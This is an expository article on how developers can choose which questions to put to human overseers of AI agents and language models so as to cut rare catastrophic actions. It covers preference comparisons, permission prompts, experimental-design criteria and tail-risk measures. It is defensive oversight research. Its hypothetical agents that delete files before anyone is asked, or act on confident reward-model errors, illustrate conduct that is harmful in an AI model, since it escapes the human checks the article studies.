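# Choosing which questions to ask human overseers to reduce catastrophic misbehavior fastest

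## What overseers are asked, and what counts as reducing catastrophe

Developers use human judgment to decide what AI systems should do. People compare a chatbot's answers, approve or refuse an agent's next step, and say which rules they want an AI system to follow. An overseer is a person whose answers train an AI system, or allow or block its actions. A query is one question for an overseer. Overseers have limited time, so they can answer only a limited number of queries, called the labeling budget.

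A developer can spend that budget on queries picked at random or can use active selection, a rule that chooses the next query based on what is already known. Active selection usually aims for accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes it as choosing each comparison to improve an estimated model of people's preferences. Someone who mainly fears a rare but very harmful action, such as an agent deleting a company's records, would rather use the budget to prevent that action. How much the two aims differ depends on what the system does with an answer and how one measures the harm.

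### How an answer enters the system

Language models are usually trained by asking overseers to compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgments. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for more recent news. The rater preferred the second answer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how much people would like the response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward responses with high predicted reward. It includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting version, because otherwise training would push the model toward whatever the reward model overrates. A newer method, direct preference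 optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. With both methods, the overseers' choices affect how the model responds to prompts they never saw.

An overseer's decision to approve or replace an action takes effect immediately. *Trial without Error* (2017), an early experiment with human intervention in Atari games, defined certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as the paddle in Pong going near the bottom of the screen. The overseer needed no skill at the game and no opinion on how to play it well, only the ability to recognize an imminent catastrophe and supply an action that averted it. This helps only with catastrophes that a last-moment correction can still prevent, and the paper acknowledges that some become unavoidable earlier.

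Overseers can also answer questions about the rules themselves. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public deliberated online about principles for a language model, and the resulting "constitution" guided the model's fine-tuning. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked the same people both kinds of question. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, then rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). For a prompt about universal basic income, one criterion was that the model should give arguments for and against.

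OpenAI used that survey to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Most of the evidence was about cases, so OpenAI had to infer rules from it. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes two methods, one led by a researcher and one by a reasoning model, and reports that participants never judged the final proposals. Inferring a rule from judgments about cases therefore adds a guess that asking about the rule directly would have avoided. But when asked directly, people may endorse a principle without picturing the cases it will decide.

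### Answers to reuse and answers that stop one action

Some queries are useful because the system will apply the answer again, and others because they stop one particular action. The wording of a query often doesn't show which kind it is. Claude Code, a coding agent, asks its user before running certain commands, and Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt about running a project's tests. "Yes" lets that one command through. "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule that covers similar commands in every future session in the same code repository. The overseer reads the same text and spends about the same effort either way, but the second answer may decide thousands of later actions.

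Reusing an approval also repeats any mistake in it. A user who wrongly saves a rule permitting deletions may lose all their files, rather than the one file lost by wrongly approving a single deletion. Broader rules increase the possible damage. In Claude Code, a rule for "git log" commands permits only viewing a project's history, while a rule for "git" followed by anything permits every git command.

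Some designs use one query both to gate the current action and to guide later ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can consult a mentor at each step. The mentor's reply supplies the action for the present situation, and the agent reuses that reply when it later meets a similar situation. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), gives the rule: continue if the current state is close to earlier relevant queries, and otherwise ask. The rule's safety depends on whether situations that look alike to the agent permit the same actions. For example, two folders may have similar names but differ in what the agent is allowed to do with them.

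### The logit model of a comparison

Overseers do not always answer the same comparison the same way, so the standard model treats an answer as a weighted coin flip. Let r(A) and r(B) be the values an overseer places on responses A and B. Then

P(overseer picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it is also the binary logit model economists fit to choices between two alternatives. The scale parameter β measures how consistently answers follow the underlying preference. When the two values differ by 1, an overseer whose scale is 4 picks the better response 98% of the time, compared with 73% at a scale of 1 and 56% at 0.25. A single scale per person may be too crude, since Liu and colleagues note that the same annotator can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable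 on others.

Hitzig and colleagues scored new responses using their participants' criteria, then had people rank them. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of the individual comparisons, and its chance of winning rose with the gap in scores, roughly following a fitted logistic curve.

The formula uses only the gap between the two values, so a comparison can show that one response is better than another without showing that either is acceptable. The curve also flattens quickly as the gap grows. At a scale of 1, an overseer would pick the worse response about once in 22,000 answers if the gap were 10 and virtually never if it were 10,000, so no realistic number of direct comparisons could distinguish the two gaps. A reward model trained this way can therefore learn that wiping a database is worse than a clumsy edit while learning little about how much worse.

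Market researchers estimate such magnitudes with conjoint analysis, in which people choose between options that differ on several features at once and the analyst infers the value of each feature from their choices. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2003) had 354 people choose among executive education programs, four at a time, that differed on eight features. The value a person places on one level of one feature is its partworth, and in the simplest version an option's total value is the sum of its partworths. For an AI assistant, the features might include whether an action can be undone and how much time it saves, and the partworths would show how many saved hours make up for an irreversible step. Doubling every partworth and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the choices alone can't distinguish large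 partworths from consistent answers. Toubia and colleagues therefore used the size of partworths to represent response accuracy in their simulations. Their questionnaire also adapted each question to the respondent's earlier answers, a form of active selection.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including both serious medical errors and bioterrorism. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat catastrophe as a matter of degree. They object to measuring an AI system against the best possible one, because a system can fall well short of the best and still do good. They consider performance harmful when it falls below baseline value, which is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline without causing a catastrophe,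 so they add a second, usually far lower reference point called orthogonal value. This is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, roughly a world without the benefits of past human effort. Performance becomes more catastrophic as it drops from the baseline toward orthogonal value.

Unlike accuracy scores, this definition separates harm from imperfection. But it measures performance as an expected value, averaged over everything the designer is unsure of. A design with a 2% chance of ruin and a 98% chance of a solid benefit can therefore average above the baseline and count as beneficial. Detecting rare disasters requires looking at the whole distribution of possible losses.

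For example, an office assistant might make 9,900 formatting edits and 100 deletions each month. Its owner prefers one of two formatting styles, and the assistant thinks each is equally likely. Every edit in the wrong style does 1 unit of harm. There is a 2% chance that the owner forbids the deletions, in which case each one does 10,000 units of harm. A single answer about style would settle how to make all the edits, and a single answer about deletions would settle whether to make any of them. Until somebody asks, the assistant picks a style at random and keeps deleting.

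The size of the gap between the two costs is made up, but their order is realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a 0-to-10 severity scale on which overwriting a scratch file rates 0 and deleting rows from a production database rates 7.

Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Without an answer from the owner, the edits have an expected loss of 0.5 × 9,900 × 1 = 4,950, and the deletions have an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 × 10,000 = 20,000, four-fifths of the total. But the assistant would make, on average, 4,950 wrong edits and only 2 forbidden deletions, so the deletions would have little effect on a score based on the share of actions it gets right.

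### Value-at-risk and its blind spot

Finance has two standard measures of tail risk, the part of possible loss that comes from rare, severe outcomes. Value-at-risk (VaR) at the 95% level is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gives 90%, 95% and 99% as commonly used levels.

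In this example, the month has 100 equally likely versions, ordered from the smallest loss on deletions to the largest. The owner allows deletions in the first 98, where the loss is 0, and forbids them in the last two, where the loss is 1,000,000. The 95% VaR is the loss in the 95th version, which is 0, and the 99% VaR is the loss in the 99th, which is 1,000,000. The CVaR is the average loss over the worst 5%, versions 96 to 100. Two of these five versions have a loss of 1,000,000 and the rest have none, so the CVaR is 2,000,000 / 5 = 400,000.

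A 95% threshold misses the catastrophe because any disaster with a probability of 5% or less lies wholly beyond it, whatever the damage. If each forbidden deletion caused a loss of ten million instead of ten thousand, the 95% VaR would still be 0. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, make the general point that the largest loss beyond VaR can increase greatly without changing VaR. A 99% threshold catches this catastrophe but would miss one with a probability of 0.5%.

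The CVaR figure needs some care, because people often describe CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR. Here VaR is 0, every version of the month is at or above 0, and that average is only 20,000. The shortcut works for smooth distributions, which is what Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed in 1999. For losses that come in lumps, Sarykalin and colleagues give a formula that splits the lump at VaR and counts only as much of it as the tail needs:

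CVaR = λ × VaR + (1 − λ) × (average of losses above VaR), where λ = (P(loss ≤ VaR) − α) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.95, λ is (0.98 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.6, and the CVaR is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400,000 again. Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, works through a similar case in which the shortcut gives 20 and the exact calculation gives 30.

| With no answer from the owner | Edits | Deletions |
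|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 50% | 2% |
| Loss if the guess is wrong | 9,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected loss | 4,950 | 20,000 |
| 95% VaR | 9,900 | 0 |
| 99% VaR | 9,900 | 1,000,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 9,900 | 400,000 |

Formatting is the dangerous part of the assistant's job when risk is measured by 95% VaR. Deletions are about four times as serious as edits when measured by expected loss, and about forty times as serious when measured by CVaR. The choice of measure therefore affects which question looks worth asking.

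*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports that CVaR has become common in risk-averse machine learning. CVaR averages the loss over a chosen share of the worst cases, so it equals the expected loss when the share includes all cases and approaches the worst-case loss as the share shrinks toward zero. Its weakness is that it depends on estimates of rare events. If the true chance that the owner forbids deletions is 1%, the CVaR falls to 200,000, and at 4% it rises to 800,000, while the 95% VaR stays at 0 throughout. Sarykalin and colleagues consider this stability an advantage of VaR when the tail is poorly modeled. That advantage seems doubtful for an overseer trying to prevent disasters, since VaR is stable here only because it excludes the disaster.

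### The chance of at least one catastrophe

When a single catastrophe is one too many, the natural measure is the chance of having any at all. Plaut and colleagues write μₜ for the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of at least one catastrophe over T actions is then

1 − μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks add up quickly under this formula. If each of 10,000 actions carries a 1-in-10,000 risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. In most theory of online learning, where agents learn as they act, the standard is only that the average shortfall per step shrink toward zero. An agent can meet it while making any number of ruinous mistakes, provided they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues instead require the agent's total chance of catastrophe to come close to the mentor's.

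Because each μₜ is conditional on what came before, the formula does not require the risks to be independent, and in the running example they are not. The owner either allows all 100 deletions or forbids them all, so the chance of at least one forbidden deletion is 2%. If each deletion instead carried an independent 2% risk, the expected loss would still be 20,000, but the chance of at least one forbidden deletion would be 87%. One question about the rule removes the shared risk, whereas independent risks would require 100 approvals or a feature that distinguishes the safe deletions from the forbidden ones.

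## What different criteria for a good question aim at

A rule for choosing queries needs a score for each candidate. Most scores measure how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about what overseers want, and others measure how much better the system could act with the answer. For the office assistant with its edits and deletions, these scores rank different questions first, and one easy precaution changes the ranking again.

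### What a single comparison can teach

Many selection rules start from Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an answer pins down the quantities behind it. Let x list the differences between two options, feature by feature, and let θ list the overseer's partworths. The gap in value between the options is xᵀθ, the sum of the differences multiplied by their partworths. Let p be the logit probability that the overseer picks option A, and let y be 1 if they pick A and 0 if they pick B. The derivation takes three lines:

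log-likelihood of the answer = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

slope of the log-likelihood in θ = β (y − p) x

expected square of the slope = β² p(1 − p) xxᵀ

The last line follows because the expected square of y − p is the variance of a weighted coin flip, p(1 − p). Information from separate answers adds up, and after many answers the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated partworths. This matrix contains the variance of each estimate and shows how the errors in different estimates are correlated.

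The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two options are equally attractive. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0196 at p = 0.98, so a developer would need about 13 comparisons at p = 0.98 to learn as much as from one at p = 0.5 with the same x. This is the mathematical argument for utility balance, which market researchers have also tried on real respondents.

Comparing two copies of the same response is perfectly balanced but teaches nothing, because x is zero. Sauré and Vielma, in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, study questionnaires that try to minimize the joint uncertainty about all partworths. They show that if beliefs about the partworths follow a normal distribution, the expected uncertainty after a question depends only on the expected gap in value between the options and the current variance of that gap. A good comparison therefore uses options that differ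 greatly on poorly understood features but come out roughly even overall, such as a fast assistant that sometimes takes irreversible steps and a slow one that never does.

The most informative overseer to ask depends on the gap between the options. When the options are evenly matched, information grows with the square of the overseer's scale, so a consistent overseer with a scale of 4 provides 16 times as much as a noisier one with a scale of 1. With a gap of 1, the advantage shrinks to about 1.4 times. With a gap of 2, the noisier overseer provides about 20 times as much, because the consistent one picks the better option almost every time, which reveals little about the size of the gap. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together for this kind of reason.

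In comparisons involving a catastrophe, one option is usually much worse than the other. At a scale of 1 and a gap of 10, p(1 − p) is about 0.000045, so a comparison with p = 0.5 carries as much Fisher information as about 5,500 of these. A rule that maximizes Fisher information will therefore almost never select a question about whether wiping a database is worse than a clumsy edit. That is sensible if the reward model already predicts the right answer. But the true p is unknown, so the rule has to use the model's estimate. If the model wrongly assigns near-certainty to an overseer permitting a deletion, the calculated information is close to zero and the rule skips the query that would expose the mistake.

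Statisticians call a design that relies on a single best guess "local". *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) lists the usual remedies: update the guess after each round of answers, average the score over a range of plausible partworths, or plan for the partworths that would make estimation hardest. Averaging helps only if the range includes the possibility the model has ruled out.

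### D-, A-, G- and c-optimality

Over a whole questionnaire, the information adds up to a matrix F, and comparing two questionnaires means reducing each F to a single number. Huan and colleagues set out the standard ways to do so, which statisticians name by letter:

- D-optimality minimizes the determinant of F⁻¹, and with it the volume of the confidence region around all the partworths together.
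- A-optimality minimizes the trace of F⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances of the separate estimates.
- G-optimality minimizes the largest variance of any prediction over a stated set of cases.
- c-optimality minimizes the variance of one chosen combination of partworths, such as the value of a single action.

Suppose a developer has 100 queries for learning how much an overseer values brevity and how much they value being able to undo an action. Each query concerns only one of these features, and all are equally informative, so the variance of each estimate is inversely proportional to the number of queries on that feature. D-optimality maximizes the product of the two query counts, which assigns 50 queries to each feature.

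Now suppose that a squared error about undoing costs 81 times as much as one about brevity. The developer should then minimize

1/n(brevity) + 81/n(undoing)

The weighted variance is lowest when moving one query from either feature to the other no longer helps. That requires 1/n(brevity)² = 81/n(undoing)², so undoing gets nine times as many queries as brevity, 90 compared with 10. The weighted variance is then 1.00, compared with 1.64 for the even split. The number of queries for each feature is proportional to the square root of the weight on its errors, because each further query on the same feature helps less. Even if errors about undoing mattered 10,000 times as much as errors about brevity, brevity would still get about one query in a hundred.

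| Criterion | Queries on brevity | Queries on undoing |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | 50 | 50 |
| A-optimality | 50 | 50 |
| G-optimality, predicting the same comparisons that overseers answer | 50 | 50 |
| Weighted variance, undoing counts 81 times | 10 | 90 |
| G-optimality, later cases nine times as extreme on undoing | 1 | 99 |
| c-optimality for undoing alone | 0 | 100 |

Measuring undoing in larger units doesn't make D-optimality respond to severity. Huan and colleagues note that D-optimal designs stay the same under any linear rescaling of the parameters, since rescaling multiplies the determinant by the same factor for every design. This is convenient for a scientist who doesn't want the results to depend on the choice between meters and feet, but it means that an overseer trying to prevent disasters can't make the criterion account for the size of a disaster.

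In 1960 Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that a design is G-optimal exactly when it is D-optimal, so G-optimality is no more promising than D-optimality, even though it concerns the worst case. The two are equivalent because, in a linear model with unit noise, adding a query multiplies the determinant of F by one plus the current variance of the prediction for that query. The most efficient way to shrink the confidence region is therefore to keep asking about the comparison with the most uncertain prediction until no prediction is much more uncertain than the rest.

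The equivalence assumes a continuous design, in which any fraction of the budget can go to any query. With only a handful of queries, rounding can make the best designs under the two criteria differ. The equivalence also assumes a linear model with the same noise for every query. For logit comparisons, the corresponding result applies to the variance multiplied by β²p(1 − p) at some assumed partworths, which gives less weight to comparisons whose outcomes look nearly certain. The cases to predict must also be the same as the cases available as queries.

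That last condition often fails in safety work. Overseers may compare only mild cases, while the deployed system meets cases that are nine times as extreme on undoing. The variance of those predictions is 81 times as high, and minimizing the largest variance puts about 99 of the 100 queries on undoing, as the table shows. D-optimality still splits the queries evenly. "Worst case" here means only the most uncertain prediction, and a prediction about a harmless question of taste can be more uncertain than one about a dangerous permission.

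### Bits and losses

Maximizing information gain has the same aim but also works for nonlinear models. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the experiment that most reduces entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. For linear models with normally distributed noise and beliefs, Huan and colleagues show that maximizing information gain is equivalent to D-optimality with a prior.

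The value of information instead compares the losses from acting before and after the answer:

value of a query = lowest expected loss now − expected value of the lowest expected loss after the answer

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) applies the same idea to recommendations, scoring a query by how much it is expected to improve the best recommendation. It also uses the score to decide when to stop asking.

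In the running example, the probability is 50% for each style and 2% for a ban on deletions. For now, deleting is the assistant's only option unless someone tells it to stop. A truthful answer to either question removes all the loss on that question.

| What one answer achieves | Asking about style | Asking about deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0.14 bits |
| Expected number of wrong actions prevented | 4,950 | 2 |
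| Value of information | 4,950 | 20,000 |
| Largest possible regret removed | 9,900 | 1,000,000 |

The 0.14 comes from the entropy formula, −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98. The owner very probably allows deletions, so on average the answer conveys little information. The style question is seven times better than the deletion question by information gain, and nearly 2,500 times better by the number of errors prevented. The deletion question is four times better by value of information.

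Regret is how much worse the assistant does than it would have done had it known the owner's wishes. Asking about style leaves a possible regret of 1,000,000, while asking about deletions leaves 9,900, so minimax regret also favors asking about deletions. A rule based on regret can stop asking questions long before it has learned everyone's preferences. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports nearly eliminating regret in simulations while much uncertainty about the rewards remained.

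This conflict is an instance of a general theorem in *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026), which studies how a program should choose its next computation before giving a final answer. That problem has the same mathematics as choosing a query. The paper's example has one fair bit, where a mistake carries a loss of ε, and one bit that equals 1 with a small probability q, where a mistake carries a loss of 1. Choosing by information gain selects the fair bit. The value of that choice, as a fraction of the best available, is ε/(2q), which becomes arbitrarily small as ε shrinks. In the office example, ε is 0.0099 and q is 0.02, so the fraction is about 0.25, the ratio of 4,950 to 20,000.

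Tuisov also identifies the task for which bits are the right measure. The system reports a probability for each possibility, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Information gain then exactly equals the value of information. This justifies using information gain when a developer wants well-calibrated predictions of preferences, but not when the system has to decide whether to delete files.

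A query's information does limit its value, which is at most L × √(I/2), where I is the information in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats) and L is the largest possible loss. For the style question, this limit is about 5,800, close to the actual value of 4,950. For the deletion question, it is about 221,000, eleven times the actual value. When L is very large, a query that provides very little information can still be worth a great deal, so low information is a poor reason to drop a question about a catastrophe.

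*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how learning the reward and learning to act well can call for different questions. Once a system knows that one action is worse than another in some situation, it can choose correctly between them. A rule aimed at learning the reward may still select questions about how much worse the action is, while a rule aimed at acting well moves on to other questions. For this reason, several recent papers on experimental design use scores based on decisions. *Action-BED* (2026) and *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) both start from the expected loss of the actions chosen after seeing the data. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) gives an example in which reducing uncertainty about predictions does not reduce the loss from decisions.

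The calculation can be useful without being very exact. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) compared the approaches on locating a source, managing an epidemic and controlling drug doses. The range of designs that were nearly optimal for the decision was substantially wider than information gain suggested. If that holds for preference queries, describing the losses correctly may matter more than finding the single best query.

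The value of information is accurate only if the assistant correctly estimates how likely each danger is. Asking about deletions is worth 1,000,000 times the probability that the owner forbids them, so it is worth less than the style question if that probability is below 0.5%. An assistant that wrongly put the probability at 0.01% would value the question at only 100. As with Fisher information, a confident error can make the query that would correct it seem to have little value. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses no probabilities, but it gives a far-fetched danger as much weight as a likely one.

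### When refraining can replace a question

The ranking so far depends on the assistant deleting files until somebody tells it not to. Suppose it can instead leave the files alone, with a loss of 50 for each deletion the owner would have allowed. Over 100 deletions, the loss is 5,000 if the owner would allow them and zero if the owner would forbid them. The expected loss is 0.98 × 5,000 = 4,900, much less than the 20,000 expected from deleting, so the assistant should leave the files alone when it has no answer.

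Asking about deletions can now prevent only the 4,900 loss from being cautious, just below the 4,950 for the style question. The largest possible regret on deletions falls from 1,000,000 to 5,000, against 9,900 on style, so minimax regret also favors asking about style. So does CVaR over the worst 5% of cases, which falls from 400,000 to 5,000 for deletions and stays at 9,900 for style. The information gain of each question stays the same because the owner's likely wishes have not changed.

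The new order is fragile. If the loss from refraining were 51 per allowed deletion instead of 50, asking about deletions would be worth 4,998 and would come first again. The minimax ranking also assumes that the assistant uses one style all month. If it formatted half the edits each way, it would lose 4,950 for certain, and the regret of 5,000 on deletions would be larger.

A more robust result is that the value of asking does not depend here on the size of the catastrophe. If each forbidden deletion did ten million units of harm instead of ten thousand, the value of asking would still be 4,900. When the system has a safe default, a query can never be worth more than what the system loses by following that default. The most valuable questions about dangerous actions are then the ones where caution would make the system repeatedly give up something useful.

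The same example shows how scoring queries one at a time can fail. Suppose an overseer reports the owner's wishes correctly 75% of the time. After one answer of "allowed", the probability that the owner forbids deletions falls from 2% to about 0.7%. The assistant should delete only if that probability is below about 0.5%, so it refrains whatever the first answer is, and that answer alone is worth nothing. A second independent "allowed" lowers the probability to 0.2%, and the assistant can delete. Together the two answers are worth about 1,500, but an assistant that looks only one query ahead would never ask for the first. Tuisov describes the same failure in tree search, where a computation can be worthless alone but lead to a valuable one.

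Caution can replace a question only if a safe action exists and the system recognizes when to take it. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent with no mentor to ask. At each step the agent either abstains, which always yields a reward of 0, or commits, which yields a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. Plaut assumes that similar inputs lead to similar rewards. His algorithm experiments only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, so it abstains on inputs far from familiar ones.

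Many situations offer no safe action like Plaut's abstention. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one that monitors a patient can do harm by staying silent. The assumption about similarity can also fail, as with the two similarly named folders. If abstaining is safe but the system doesn't recognize the danger, it won't abstain, and the value of asking returns to 20,000. Abstaining also teaches the agent nothing about what the owner would allow, so the loss from caution recurs with every deletion until someone asks.

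### What recent preference-learning theory optimizes

Recent theoretical work does much more than apply D-optimality to comparisons. It includes guarantees about how many queries a given goal requires, and the goals differ more than the methods do.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want a model that predicts the preferred response correctly for every pair in a collection. They point out that D- and G-optimality consider only the width of a confidence interval and ignore where it lies. If the interval for a value gap runs from 2 to 6, it is wide, but the sign is already clear. If it runs from −0.1 to 0.2, it is narrow, and the model still cannot tell which response people prefer. Their design therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its value gap and minimizes the largest ratio. A simpler version asks next about the pair with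 the largest

half-width of the confidence interval − size of the estimated gap

Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many queries. In their example, one of d separate comparisons has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. Always querying the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² queries, while the new rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new rule needs 200 queries instead of 10,000.

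However, a rule that must get the sign of every value gap right is poorly suited to preventing severe harm, because it uses most of its queries on the pairs where a mistake matters least. The size of the gap is also the size of the loss from a mistake, so settling a gap of 0.1 takes about a hundred times as many queries as settling a gap of 1 and prevents a tenth of the loss. Zhao and Jun reject an alternative measure, the largest shortfall between the best response and the one the system picks, partly because it ignores how the lower-ranked responses compare, but that measure does distinguish small mistakes from large ones. Their proof that the method is near-optimal also weakens as the largest gap grows. By their formula, the constant is about 7 when the largest gap is 4 and about 2,750 when it is 10.

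In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), the overseer compares whole sequences of actions. The agent samples plausible reward parameters, finds a good policy for them, carries it out and asks for comparisons. An improved version collects sequences in batches and uses optimal design to select which pairs to show. For the basic algorithm, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √(κd³T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of reward parameters, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The factor κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the overseer prefers one sequence to the other. If reward gaps between sequences can reach 10, some answers are nearly certain and κ is about 22,000, which multiplies the bound by √κ, or almost 150.

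This guarantee, like others about average shortfall, allows rare ruinous mistakes. The procedure also requires the agent to carry out the behavior before anyone compares it. That is harmless in a simulator, but an agent working on a real database could do the damage before a human is asked the first question.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, come closer to scoring queries by their consequences. Their method chooses which comparisons a language model should judge, and uses a smaller set of human labels to separate human preferences from the judge's biases. It then minimizes

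½ × trace(G × I⁻¹)

where I is the information about human preferences that remains after allowing for judge bias, and G measures how much a small error in each reward parameter would change the trained model's behavior. This is weighted variance again, with the weights taken from the policy. Du and colleagues prove a minimax result: near the assumed parameters, no way of estimating the reward from the chosen comparisons can have a lower worst-case policy loss to leading order, and their estimator attains this limit.

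They tested the method on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public platform where people compare chatbots' answers. Each figure below is an average over 17 judges, 15 budgets and 15 random splits of the data. Regret is relative to a reference model they fitted to separate human data.

| How the method chose comparisons | Policy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy in predicting human choices |
|---|---|---|
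| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Most uncertain outcome (entropy) | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimality | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Du and colleagues' design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Choosing questions by D-optimality led to half the regret of choosing them at random but marginally lower accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the benefit. Choosing the most uncertain outcomes, which amounts to utility balance that ignores x, did worse than collecting no new labels.

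But the weight G reflects average behavior, because it depends on how often each prompt occurs and how much the policy's likely responses differ. If two responses are equally likely, the difference between them gets a weight proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one of them has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the weight is about 0.0001, some 2,500 times smaller, however harmful that response is. The exact policy loss would count the response's harm in proportion to its probability. The design relies on an approximation that holds only when the reward model's errors are small, which is not the case when the model is confidently wrong about a catastrophe.

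None of these three lines of theory gives severe losses extra weight when choosing queries. Related work does give them extra weight, but when training the model on answers that overseers have already given. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes applying CVaR to the policy, by training a model to maximize average reward over the worst share of its responses to each prompt. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) trains with CVaR on a safety dataset that labels harm at three levels of severity. If the reward model has not learned from the overseers' answers that an action is disastrous, the action will not appear among the worst responses, and CVaR gives no protection against it.

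The closest thing to a tail-sensitive rule for choosing questions comes from general experimental design. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) notes that the usual score averages over all the data an experiment might produce, and offers average value-at-risk, another name for CVaR, as an alternative. At a level of 0.9, this selects the experiment that leaves the least uncertainty on average across the worst tenth of possible results. A developer could adapt the method to preference queries, but would have to replace uncertainty with loss, because the answers that leave the most uncertainty are not necessarily the ones that lead to the most harm.

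## What theory says no choice of questions can guarantee

Every score for ranking queries depends on some idea of where the danger might be. A developer with no such idea can only check cases and count failures, and ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of cases.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an overseer reviews n randomly chosen actions and finds nothing harmful. If a share p of all actions were harmful, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

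(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered this formula to surgeons who want to know how common a complication might be when none of their patients has had it. By the same formula, showing that at most 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful requires checking about 30,000 actions and finding none harmful. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure.

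Small risks add up over many actions, so keeping the total risk of catastrophe over T actions below 5% requires a catastrophe rate per action below about 0.05/T. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 60T random test cases without a catastrophe. An overseer could review and approve all T actions individually with one sixtieth as many queries, so random testing alone saves overseers no work when even one catastrophe is unacceptable.

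When a disaster takes several steps, what testers can conclude from an agent's failures also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four milestones, where testers have watched an agent fail ten times at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that its total chance of finishing the task stays within 1% for at least 169 attempts. That falls to only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more capable in deployment than in the test, which testers cannot check from the test itself.

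The 3/n bound is also a poor estimate of risk. A developer who has tested one feature 30 times and another 30,000 times would get bounds of 10% and 0.01%. A developer who relied on these bounds would direct the next queries to the least-tested feature, even if it is harmless. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such upper bounds, meant to be conservative, may backfire when people use them to make decisions. They recommend using all the available information about the likely rate.

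Overseers can check fewer actions if they know where harm cannot occur. If only deletions can do serious harm, and they make up 1% of an assistant's actions, finding no harm in 300 deletions is as strong evidence of safety as finding none in 30,000 actions of all kinds. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* applies the same principle to programs by proving most possible inputs safe and sampling only from the rest.

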